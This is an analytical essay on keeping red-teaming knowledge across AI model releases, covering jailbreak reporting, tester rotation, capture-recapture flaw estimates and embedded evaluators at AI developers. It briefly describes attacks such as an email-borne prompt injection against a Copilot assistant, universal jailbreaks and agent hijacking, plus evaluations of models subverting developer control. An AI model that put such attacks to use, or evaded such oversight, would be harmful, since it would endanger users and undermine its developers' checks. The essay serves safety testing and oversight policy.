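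AI developers have an advantage over banks because they can store an exact copy of a model and run the same attack on the old and new versions side by side, which is the kind of mirror test that Scarfone and colleagues call for. A bank can't preserve last year's network, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that even a purpose-built copy of a live system usually differs from it enough to hide some flaws. The AI developer would also need to store the filters and instructions that surrounded the model, since these may have changed without any retraining.

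AI models can also be tested more often. Scarfone and colleagues say that yearly penetration tests may be enough because of their high cost and the risk of damage to working systems. Trying to get past a chatbot's refusals seldom breaks anything, and a developer can do it thousands of times on a private copy, so a yearly schedule is a poor fit for most AI testing. Tests of AI agents that can act on real websites are riskier and need the same care as a penetration test.

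The client's motives differ too. A bank that hires penetration testers is mainly protecting itself and loses money if it ignores the report, whereas much of the harm from a jailbreak falls on people other than the developer. Developers still have strong reasons to fix jailbreaks, including their reputations and their own safety policies, but they may have less reason than a bank to pay for a second visit. This is an argument for requiring one, and the payment card industry reached a similar conclusion about shops that held customers' card numbers.

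### Naming and reporting flaws in AI models

Most jailbreaks have no equivalent of a CVE number. Two testers who break the same model have no standard way to tell whether they found the same flaw. A tester who starts work on a new model also can't look up the known weaknesses of the previous one.

A jailbreak would fit awkwardly into a CVE record, which normally lists a product, the affected versions and often the version that contains the fix. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, with a different success rate on each, and its success may depend on filters that a company can change without telling anyone. People may also disagree about whether it is a flaw, since one company's policy may allow an answer that another's forbids.

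Some AI flaws fit the CVE system. In June 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a fault in its 365 Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker steal a company's data by sending an email for the assistant to read. Although this was a prompt injection, it fit the system because it affected one product, led to a conventional security breach and had a fix that Microsoft could apply. A prompt that gets a model to explain dangerous chemistry has none of these features.

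Ordinary software also has well-established routes for reporting flaws. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives the maker a fixed period to repair it, and then publishes the details. Project Zero's usual limit is 90 days. Publication lets later testers learn from the finding, even if they work for competitors. Publication is harder to justify for a jailbreak that produces weapons advice, since 90 days may not be enough for a complete fix.

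*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI. It would have a standard report form, programmes at each developer that accept reports from anyone and protect people who test in good faith, and a coordination centre to pass on reports of flaws that affect several companies. A form that recorded the model version and the steps to reproduce a failure would help a new tester even if the report stayed private. It is unclear how many developers accept reports in this form, or whether such a centre exists.

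The companies have made a more limited arrangement among themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. In principle, a jailbreak found by one member's contractor could now reach the other members without being published. They share this information privately, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The agreement is also between the developers, so a contractor who finds a jailbreak for one of them and starts work for another the next month still has to keep quiet about it and hope that the first developer passed it on.

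## When is it better to bring in new testers?

Changing testers can be a deliberate choice. OpenAI told applicants to its *Red Teaming Network* (2023) that it would favour new perspectives in later campaigns. In *Early access for safety testing*, it invited more safety researchers to try its next models, hoping they would bring "fresh perspectives". A developer that always rehired the same testers would retain their knowledge, but it might also continue to overlook the problems they missed.

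### The case for changing testers

Testers have habits. One who likes to disguise harmful requests as fiction will try many kinds of fiction before trying anything else, and after a few weeks has probably used up most of the ideas that come naturally. Someone with a different background may start with an approach the first tester would never have tried.

Long relationships can also make testers less independent. They may come to like the developer's engineers, accept their explanations too easily or rely on the fees. The developer learns how the testers work, too. Federsel (2024) writes in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* that when a financial auditor uses the same approach every year, managers can more easily predict the checks and hide errors elsewhere. An AI developer could benefit from predictable tests without hiding anything. If it trained each model against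 a familiar team's favourite attacks, that team's next report would look better, even if the model were no safer against anyone else.

Sometimes the old team has the wrong skills, as when OpenAI moved from testing GPT-4 to testing an image generator. A developer with three chemists on permanent contracts may also keep testing chemistry just because they are on staff.

The last argument for changing testers, that it limits each person's dangerous knowledge, is less clear-cut. Suppose a developer needs ten testers for each of four models. With a permanent team, ten people end up knowing the best attacks on all four models, while with a new team each time, 40 people each know the attacks on one. Changing testers limits how much any one person could leak or sell, but it gives four times as many people something to leak. It is safer if the danger comes from someone accumulating many techniques,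 and riskier if a single universal jailbreak is enough to do serious harm.

### What bug bounties show about newcomers

The most direct evidence that new people find new flaws comes from bug bounties for ordinary software. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organisations. Within a single programme, each participant's finds dropped off quickly. On the fitted curve, a participant was about 1.4% as likely to reach a tenth rewarded flaw as a first. When finds were counted across all the programmes, the figure was about 9%.

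The same people could evidently find more flaws when they moved to different software. Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory that each tester has a particular mix of skills and ways of thinking. Once testers have found the flaws that suit their mix, the remaining ones are much harder for them to find, though not necessarily for somebody else.

A programme with twice as many participants received about 2.1 times as many valid reports. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise organisations to focus on recruiting people who have never taken part, rather than on keeping those who have already done well. They criticise Uber's 2016 bounty, which the company designed partly to find people to hire, because it might discourage everyone who didn't expect a job offer.

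This is weaker support for changing testers than it first appears. Maillart and colleagues didn't know how long anybody had spent looking. People may have stopped finding flaws in a programme because they had left for an easier one, and each new programme that opened in a month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme. Programmes with more people may also have found more flaws partly because software with many flaws attracts more people. The upper limit on how many flaws one person finds in a programme is also uncertain, since the article puts it at about 40 in one place and about 400 in another.

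Whether to bring in new AI testers depends largely on whether the next model is more like a continuation of the same programme or the start of a new one. In the HackerOne data, the number of flaws found each week had fallen to about a fifth of its early level a year after launch. Maillart and colleagues expect a major update to make flaws easier to find again, and a new AI model is at least a major update. Someone who had run out of ideas for attacking GPT-5 might have found plenty to do with its successor. The HackerOne results therefore support changing testers during a long campaign on one model more strongly than changing them between models.

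*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) uses Google's own records to separate newcomers from veterans. The records cover 957 flaws that 487 people found in 2023 and 2024. In July 2024, Google raised its rewards by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. Discoveries in the top category rose from about one every three months to more than three a month.

Both groups contributed to the rise. Veterans, meaning anyone who had sent Google a report before the change, found fewer flaws overall but more of the valuable ones. Newcomers found more flaws in every high-value category. However, the number of newcomers hardly changed, and the vast majority never found a valid flaw. Their gain came from a few very productive people. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these people were talented beginners or experts who had moved from another company's bounty program. They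 also left out flaws from special grants and events, which Google often aims at its best researchers, so they probably undercounted what the best veterans found.

Hiring newcomers is a gamble, since only a few of them may find much. A bounty suits this gamble because it pays only those who find something. A developer that hires ten new red teamers by the day has to pay all ten, and in a short engagement it may not discover which of them are good until the contract is nearly over.

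Newcomers may also add variety. Peters (2015) reported in *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* that Penn State researchers found a growing community of testers reported more kinds of flaws as well as more flaws. Two of those researchers later worked with Maillart, so this evidence is not fully independent of Maillart's work.

Security professionals disagree about how far having more testers can make up for having less skilled ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, calling the idea of "many eyes" a convenient myth. It also quotes a supporter of bounties, who says that the top performers are "orders of magnitude more productive than newcomers" but that many newcomers rise quickly.

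### What happens when companies change auditors

People have argued about this for much longer in financial auditing. A company can change its audit firm, or keep the firm and change the partner in charge of the audit. A European Union regulation that took effect in 2016 requires both kinds of change. Listed companies must normally change firms after ten years, although countries may allow 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it together. The partner must change after seven years.

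New auditors seem to miss more fraud. Carcello et al. compared companies cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies that were not. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a company, and they found no evidence that it was more likely in long relationships. But this doesn't prove that the auditors' inexperience was the cause. Companies sometimes change auditors after a disagreement, or because they want a more lenient opinion, and those companies may be more likely to have something to hide.

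The Netherlands offers a better test, because many companies there changed audit firms in the expectation that the law would require it. De Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, found that 74 of 114 listed companies did so at least once over the financial years 2012 to 2016. None of the seven possible signs of a strict or independent auditor they examined, such as late accounts and profit warnings, differed significantly in a new auditor's first year. The one clear result was that in the departing auditor's last year, the odds of a profit warning or a write-down were about a third of those in ordinary years. Departing auditors may have stopped pushing for them, though there could be other reasons.

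In an accompanying survey by de Jong and colleagues, 57% of respondents thought mistakes were more likely in a first-year audit, and 18% disagreed. The survey measured opinions, not actual mistakes. Some auditors evidently shared the concern, because in 17 of the first-year audits they listed it being their first year as one of the most important issues.

There are also signs that scrutiny weakens over time. De Jong and colleagues mention research linking long audit engagements to more favourable reports and to higher "materiality" thresholds, the size of error an auditor will ignore. The European Commission relied on this research.

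The results from Italy are more encouraging about changing the partner who leads an audit, but not about changing the whole firm. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) covers Italian companies from 2006 to 2012, when the law required a new partner after six years and a new firm after nine. A new partner was associated with a 26% to 36% fall in several measures of suspicious accounting, such as profits that the company's activity didn't seem to explain. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement.

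One possible reason is that a new partner inherits the firm's methods, most of its team and the working papers from earlier audits, whereas a new firm starts with much less. If so, it is best to change the person in charge and keep the records. Horton and colleagues give another explanation, which would support changing firms. Partners may have worked harder because they knew a rival firm would eventually take over and could expose their mistakes. The researchers had no data on how Italian partners performed without firm rotation, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

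Since 2017, auditors of listed companies in the EU have had to publish their "key audit matters", the issues that mattered most in that year's audit. Federsel compared these from one year to the next in 6,103 annual reports from 2018 to 2022, covering 1,542 companies in 29 European countries. The table gives the average per report.

| | Reports | New matters | Matters kept from last year | Last year's matters dropped | Share that were new |
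|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same firm and partner | 4,459 | 0.53 | 1.94 | 0.61 | 19% |
| Same firm, new partner | 1,089 | 0.62 | 1.87 | 0.71 | 22% |
| New firm | 555 | 1.03 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 37% |

After allowing for differences between the companies, Federsel found that a new firm raised the share of new matters by 18 percentage points, while a new partner raised it by only 3. The effect appeared only in the year of the change. Federsel takes this as evidence for requiring new firms, which seems to contradict the Italian results. But Horton and colleagues measured signs of poor accounting, while Federsel measured a change in the auditor's focus, which can happen without the audit getting any better.

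Dropped issues deserve as much attention as new ones. New audit firms raised about twice as many new issues as auditors who stayed, but they also dropped nearly twice as many old ones, so the total hardly changed. Some of the dropped issues were presumably resolved, but a new red team that found new jailbreaks and never checked the old ones would produce the same pattern.

These results apply to AI testing only loosely, mainly because the time scales are so different. A tester who works with a developer for three weeks and then leaves never reaches the long relationship that the EU's rules aim to prevent. They are always in their first year, when auditors seem to make the most mistakes. (Independence is a more serious worry for evaluators who work inside a developer for months.)

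Short contracts don't guarantee independence either. A red-teaming firm on a two-week contract can hope to win another by being lenient, which an audit firm at the end of its maximum term can't do. To get the benefits of a maximum term, a developer would have to set one in advance, for example by deciding to hire a firm for three models and exclude it from the fourth.

### What two teams can show

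If one team reports 30 flaws, there might be 31 in total or 3,000, and the developer can't tell which from that team's work alone, however good the team is. If a second team attacks the same model independently, the developer can estimate how many flaws both teams missed.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose that team A finds 30 flaws, team B finds 24, and 12 of these are the same. Team B found 12 of team A's 30 flaws, or 40%. If team B also found 40% of all the flaws in the model, then its 24 finds imply a total of 60:

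total = (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ shared finds = 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

The teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so about 18 of an estimated 60 remain unseen. Because the numbers are small, the margin of error is wide. A standard formula gives a range of roughly 42 to 75 flaws in total, so anywhere from none to more than 30 could remain unseen.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions. The set of flaws must stay the same, so the developer can't fix team A's finds before team B starts or give team B a later checkpoint. The teams must work separately. A flaw that is easy for one team must not also be easier than average for the other. And somebody has to decide correctly which finds are the same, which is difficult for jailbreaks because they have no agreed names. Small changes in that judgement make a large difference:

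| Finds judged to be the same | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 80 | 35 |
| 12 | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| 15 | 39 | 48 | 9 |

The assumption about easy flaws is the one most likely to fail. A model might have 20 obvious flaws and 100 subtle ones. Team A finds 15 of the obvious flaws and 15 of the subtle ones, and team B finds 14 and 10. If the teams work independently, they should have about 12 finds in common, 10.5 obvious and 1.5 subtle. These totals match the first example, so the estimate is still 60. But the model has 120 flaws, and the teams have missed 78 of them rather than the estimated 18.

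Two teams that learned from the same published jailbreaks and use the same software will find and miss many of the same flaws. The large overlap in their findings will make the model look nearly free of flaws, so a developer should usually treat any flaw count estimated from that overlap as a minimum.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If team A concentrates on chemistry and team B on hacking, they might share only three finds, and the formula would give a total of 240. The overlap would be small because the teams had divided the work, so it would be very weak evidence of how many flaws were left.

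It is hard to define a single flaw in an AI model because thousands of different prompts may exploit the same weakness. To measure how much two red teams' findings overlap, a developer would first need to group them, perhaps by method of attack and type of harm. No developer appears to have published this overlap for two teams that attacked the same checkpoint, although any company that hires several firms at once could calculate it.

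Hiring a different team for each new model doesn't show a developer what its testers are missing, because the model changes along with the team. A developer that can afford two teams would learn more about those gaps by having both attack the same model than by having them test successive models.

### New people with old records

Most of the arguments for new testers support changing the people, which a developer can do without losing its records. OpenAI's published contract terms leave findings under its control, so it could give a new tester the old reports on the first day. The tester would still bring different habits and have no existing friendships with the engineers.

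The risk is that the old reports will shape what the newcomer tries. The EU requires a departing audit firm to prepare a hand-over file for the next one. De Jong and colleagues found that more respondents wanted improvements to this file than to any other part of the transition, but one respondent objected that an extensive hand-over conflicted with the idea of a fresh perspective. Shared habits may also explain why Federsel found little change when only the audit partner was new, since the new partner had the old files and most of the old team.

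AI developers can avoid much of this problem by controlling when testers see the records. A newcomer can attack the model for a few days before reading them. If the newcomer finds a failure that is already on file, the developer learns that its fix didn't work and that an outsider can find the failure without help.

Developers can also replace only part of the team. EU rules favour gradual change among the senior staff on an audit, and Park's study of New York hospitals also favoured a mixture of employees and contractors over a large majority of either. The EU's DORA rules mix the two differently, by requiring financial firms that use their own testers to hire outsiders for every third test.

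A developer with six testers and ten working days could combine these ideas as follows:

1. It rehires three people who tested the previous model and adds three who have never tested any of its models.
2. For the first four days, the two groups attack the same checkpoint separately. The returning testers use the old records, and the newcomers don't see them.
3. On the fifth day, the groups compare what they found. The overlap gives a rough minimum for the number of flaws, though the returning group's use of old records makes the two searches less alike.
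4. For the remaining days, each newcomer works with a returning tester and has access to everything, including failed attacks.
5. For the next model, the three returning testers leave, the three newcomers return, and the developer hires three more.

Each tester would work on two models in a row, so half the team would always know the previous one. No tester would stay long enough to become very close to the developer, and everyone would know in advance which engagement would be their last. The developer would still need automatic tests for the old attacks.

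The mix of new and returning testers should depend on the job. A team needs more newcomers when it is testing a new kind of product, or a model on which the current testers have stopped finding anything. The people who found a failure should check whether its repair works, if they are available. When a team has only three working days, newcomers would probably do better to read the old records before they start.

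## Do standing and embedded testers solve the problem?

A developer can avoid starting again with every model by letting the same outside organisation test successive releases. British and American government institutes have had long-running access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and in 2026 both companies began giving private evaluators space in their offices. These arrangements preserve knowledge between models, but most of the private ones are temporary, and so far all depend on the developer's consent.

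### What the government institutes gained by staying

When NIST announced the American agreements in 2024, it said they included access to each company's major new models before and after release. Access after release lets testers check whether a fix works in the product people use.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how consultations with the two institutes grew into continuing access over about a year. The institutes attacked several successive versions of the constitutional classifiers, the filters that Anthropic had also opened to bounty hunters. Anthropic gave them its safeguards reports, its records of known vulnerabilities and the classifiers' live scores. The testers could therefore start from what Anthropic already knew and see how close a failed attack had come.

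The institutes also used an automated system to improve one of their weaker jailbreaks step by step until it became a universal one. After another finding, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness instead of blocking a single attack. It concluded that sustained work lets outside teams build "deep system expertise" and find more complex vulnerabilities.

OpenAI and the British institute went further in 2025 by not tying their work to any one launch. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began attacking the company's biological safeguards in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The teams met about once a week, and the institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities in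 detail. The people who found a failure came back repeatedly to attack the fix, a step missing from OpenAI's 2024 description of a red teaming campaign.

The institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack then took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it. The same institute ran the attacks throughout, so the improvement was probably real and not the result of a switch to weaker testers.

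CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. On further analysis, it combined the flaws with an agent-hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI's access had ended after the first analysis, it might have reported the flaws as harmless.

OpenAI says that ongoing collaborations can yield more than one-off evaluations before a release. The British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives much of the credit to in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that are not public. All the parties have reason to speak well of the partnership, and the access makes it hard to tell how much the length of the partnership contributed. OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models with some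 guardrails removed, let it read the reasoning of the safety monitors, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A new team with the same help might have found many of the same flaws in a month. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that separates the effect of a longer collaboration from that of deeper access.

### Access that a company can withdraw

In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The institute had received Mythos 5 when that model launched in April.

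The institute kept its knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards, built up over several generations of models, but could not use it when it would have been most useful. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute missed the period when Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch. It was due to receive Mythos 5.1 later and could then try its old attacks.

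American policy on testing was also unsettled. In April, Transformer reported that CAISI would get a new director, Chris Fall. According to CIO Dive, President Trump was due to sign an order in May creating a voluntary review of AI models before release, but scrapped it on the day. The White House then issued a different order on advanced AI in early June. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by proposing mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models, though regulators would not decide whether a company could deploy them. A legal requirement like this would stop a developer from skipping a round of testing, but the government's testers could still leave for better-paid jobs.

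### Fixed, flexible and continuous assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to decide how long one should last. The paper comes mainly from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

A fixed assessment ends on an agreed date, so both sides can plan their staff time, which may make them more willing to take part. But evaluators have to choose the length before they understand the systems well enough to know how long the work will take. As the deadline approaches, they also have a reason to ignore a surprising result, because following it up might leave the planned work unfinished.

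The first estimate of how long an investigation will take can be far too low. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. They spent six days there, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits to clear up questions about earlier drafts of their report. Even then, they could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

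A flexible assessment continues until the evaluators have met agreed criteria, such as finishing a set of tests and answering each question with enough confidence. This gives them time to repair a broken test and run it again. But costs are harder to predict, and the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. A maximum length would limit the commitment. There is still a gap between one assessment and the next.

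Continuous assessment removes that gap. American meat inspection is the strictest example Charnock and colleagues give, because a plant cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. The nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and a banking regulator has a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

The argument for continuous assessment is largely that evaluators keep what they learn. They come to know how one developer's systems work, so they don't have to repeat introductory meetings and requests for information. They can follow a repair to completion and test it again after the surrounding system changes. If there is an incident, they already have legal agreements, working accounts and some idea of whom to ask.

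Continuous assessment also takes more work. The evaluator must commit staff indefinitely, and the developer must supervise them, protect its secrets and have engineers answer questions. Long contact may make the evaluators less independent. Charnock and colleagues accept that periodic reviews could be enough where systems change slowly, but expect few such cases in AI. They recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every three months. Where that isn't yet possible, they suggest flexible reviews at regular intervals, with extra ones after serious incidents or large changes.

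This reasoning is persuasive for the mostly internal systems they have in mind. An evaluator needs time inside the company to understand how it monitors its own AI agents. But Charnock and colleagues say that evaluating a final model before release typically requires only remote access. A chemist who tries to get past a chatbot's refusals can therefore work remotely, but she still needs OpenAI to bring her back for the next model.

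Evaluators can also return regularly without being embedded. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whole companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a long questionnaire. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when the companies release models. Asking the same questions each time would let METR see what had changed, even if different people read the answers.

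### The private arrangements of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have used the word "embedded" for very different commitments. METR's first pilot at Anthropic, in March 2026, involved one person for three weeks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access, and compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. OpenAI's four agreements followed in November.

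The table sets out the main terms. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Arrangement | Length | Outside staff | Scope | Publication | Plans to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Three weeks | 1 | Red teaming part of the monitoring of internal AI agents | Public report with redactions | Tentative plan for a follow-up |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Ongoing | 6 | Risk assessments with employee-like access | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Continuous access promised |
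| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | 6 | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control during training, testing or internal use | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | — | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Public report with redactions and no results on internal-only models | Both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
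| METR at OpenAI | — | — | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a separate test of its monitors | Independent, subject to redactions and possible delays | Two assessments intended |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Analysing models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Lessons published as the work progresses | — |

Only METR's current arrangement at Anthropic is clearly open-ended. At least two of OpenAI's have a set scope, an end date and a report to deliver. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement that runs across the Christmas holidays. These pilots give evaluators better access than they had before, but OpenAI could still start again with a different organisation each time.

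Some of them are far larger than earlier engagements, though. If all six people from Apollo work full time for four months, they will contribute about 104 person-weeks, compared with three in METR's March pilot. OpenAI will probably also release another model during those four months, since it released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between April and September 2026.

The organisations also know OpenAI already. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the new work builds on joint research into training that discourages scheming and into how models behave when they know someone is watching. METR had recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has a preliminary agreement to assess them again. Transluce has published its intention to return and a rough date, which is more than OpenAI promised members of its Red Teaming Network, but the details of the visit are not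 final.

### How much an embedded evaluator can see

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. It can ask for more during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That list would help its successors decide what to negotiate for before they start.

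Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected most to the limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance.

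These limits reduce what an evaluator can learn from a long stay. Much of what an outsider lacks is knowledge of which engineer understands a filter, or why a team abandoned an earlier fix. People often pass on such knowledge informally and may never write it down. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

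Apollo is also limited in how it can use its conversations with OpenAI employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish a claim based on an employee's remarks unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. To him, Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. That makes Goodfire a weaker check on the company, but it may be good for continuity, since the people who learn from the work will also train the next model.

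Before the pilots, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little without enough access, resources or influence on decisions. A day earlier, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a strong reason to let evaluators in sooner, but whether the same evaluators should stay for the next model is a separate question.

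### Yearly audits and conclusions that expire

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The audits will begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

A yearly audit guarantees a return visit but preserves little of a red teamer's skill, because it checks compliance with requirements such as publishing a safety framework, and a different auditor could do the work each year. The audits might still help if the auditor asks for records of earlier failures, because the developer would then have a reason to keep them organized.

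*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) argues that audit conclusions should expire. This suits AI well, because a judgement about one model and its safeguards may be wrong after the next round of training. An expiry date would also make a lapse in testing visible. At present a developer can keep citing an assessment of an older system, and readers have to work out how much has changed.

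Companies have made a looser promise at the national level. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. This pledge requires companies to involve outsiders, but a developer could apparently satisfy it by hiring a new firm for every model.

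### Friendship, secrecy and a shortage of evaluators

Evaluators who stay a long time may become too close to the company they evaluate. The blogger SE Gyges makes this case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from dealing with Anthropic. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

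Parts of this objection have answers. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, and it published the ties that Gyges complains about. Charnock and colleagues suggest that coworkers who are not embedded should review the findings, and that evaluators should wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed or with its competitors. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before making a similar move. Rotating staff periodically would also help, though some knowledge would be lost, as happens in financial auditing.

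The complaint about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't ask its examiner to leave, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and the British institute's experience with Mythos 5.1 shows that even a long-standing partner can miss a round of testing. Ending METR's access would bring Anthropic bad publicity, which gives METR some protection. But an evaluator who has spent two years learning one company's systems has more to lose from a quarrel than one who was about to leave.

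Secrecy creates a different problem for continuity. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

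That is reasonably honest with readers, and it probably matters little to METR's team while they remain at Anthropic. But if another organisation took over, it would inherit a public report without most of the key evidence. Transluce has a better arrangement, because the complete version of its findings goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could give that version to the next assessor, although the terms Transluce has announced include no commitment to do so.

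Few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may have to take staff away from pre-deployment tests and research, at least until growing demand attracts more people. METR now has six people at Anthropic and plans two assessments at OpenAI. It has also tested models for Amazon and surveyed Google and Meta. It can therefore compare companies and carry general lessons between them. But if METR overlooks a type of failure, it may do so at several leading developers, and if it lost its funding, they would all lose an experienced evaluator at once.

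Anthropic has started to divide the work among more evaluators. It uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture and has talked to Hugging Face, but its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests are particularly useful when a developer depends on one evaluator, because a replacement could run them from the first day.

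A standing team can also lose its original members, even if the team itself continues. If each person has a one-in-five chance of leaving in any year, a lone evaluator has a 49% chance of leaving within three years. A team of six would on average still have three of its original members after that time, and would have only about a 1% chance of losing all six. This is a good reason to prefer a team to one person. But the three who stay may not know what the other three learned, so a permanent team needs good records almost as much as a temporary one does.

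### Cheaper ways to keep a tester's knowledge

Embedding suits organisations that study a developer's internal systems. For an individual expert who spends ten days on a model, a few extra clauses in the contract could prevent much of the loss of knowledge. The numbers of days in this table are illustrative and are based on the next model arriving eight months later.

| Addition to a ten-day contract | Extra paid days | What it could preserve | Main weakness |
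|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | 1 | Failed attacks and the reasons for severity ratings | The next tester may not have been hired yet |
| Retest of the fix | 2 | The tester's ideas for getting around it | The fix may arrive late |
| Retainer of half a day a month | 4 | Practice, and a better chance that the tester is free | The tester depends more on one client |
| Overlap with the next tester | 2 | Skill that is hard to write down | Both people must be available |

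All four would bring the total to 19 days, nearly double the original contract. That is still far fewer than the roughly 170 weekdays the developer would have to pay a full-time employee for over the same eight months. A developer that can afford only one or two should probably start with the handover and the retest, which together add three days.

The handover needs to be paid work with a definite product, because a tester asked to do it unpaid on the last afternoon has neither the time nor the incentive that Drexler and Schoar's loan officers needed. The developer could ask for a short document on what nearly worked and what the tester would try next, followed by a recorded conversation. It could hold back a small part of the fee until a member of its staff, standing in for a successor who may not yet exist, has reproduced the main findings from the notes.

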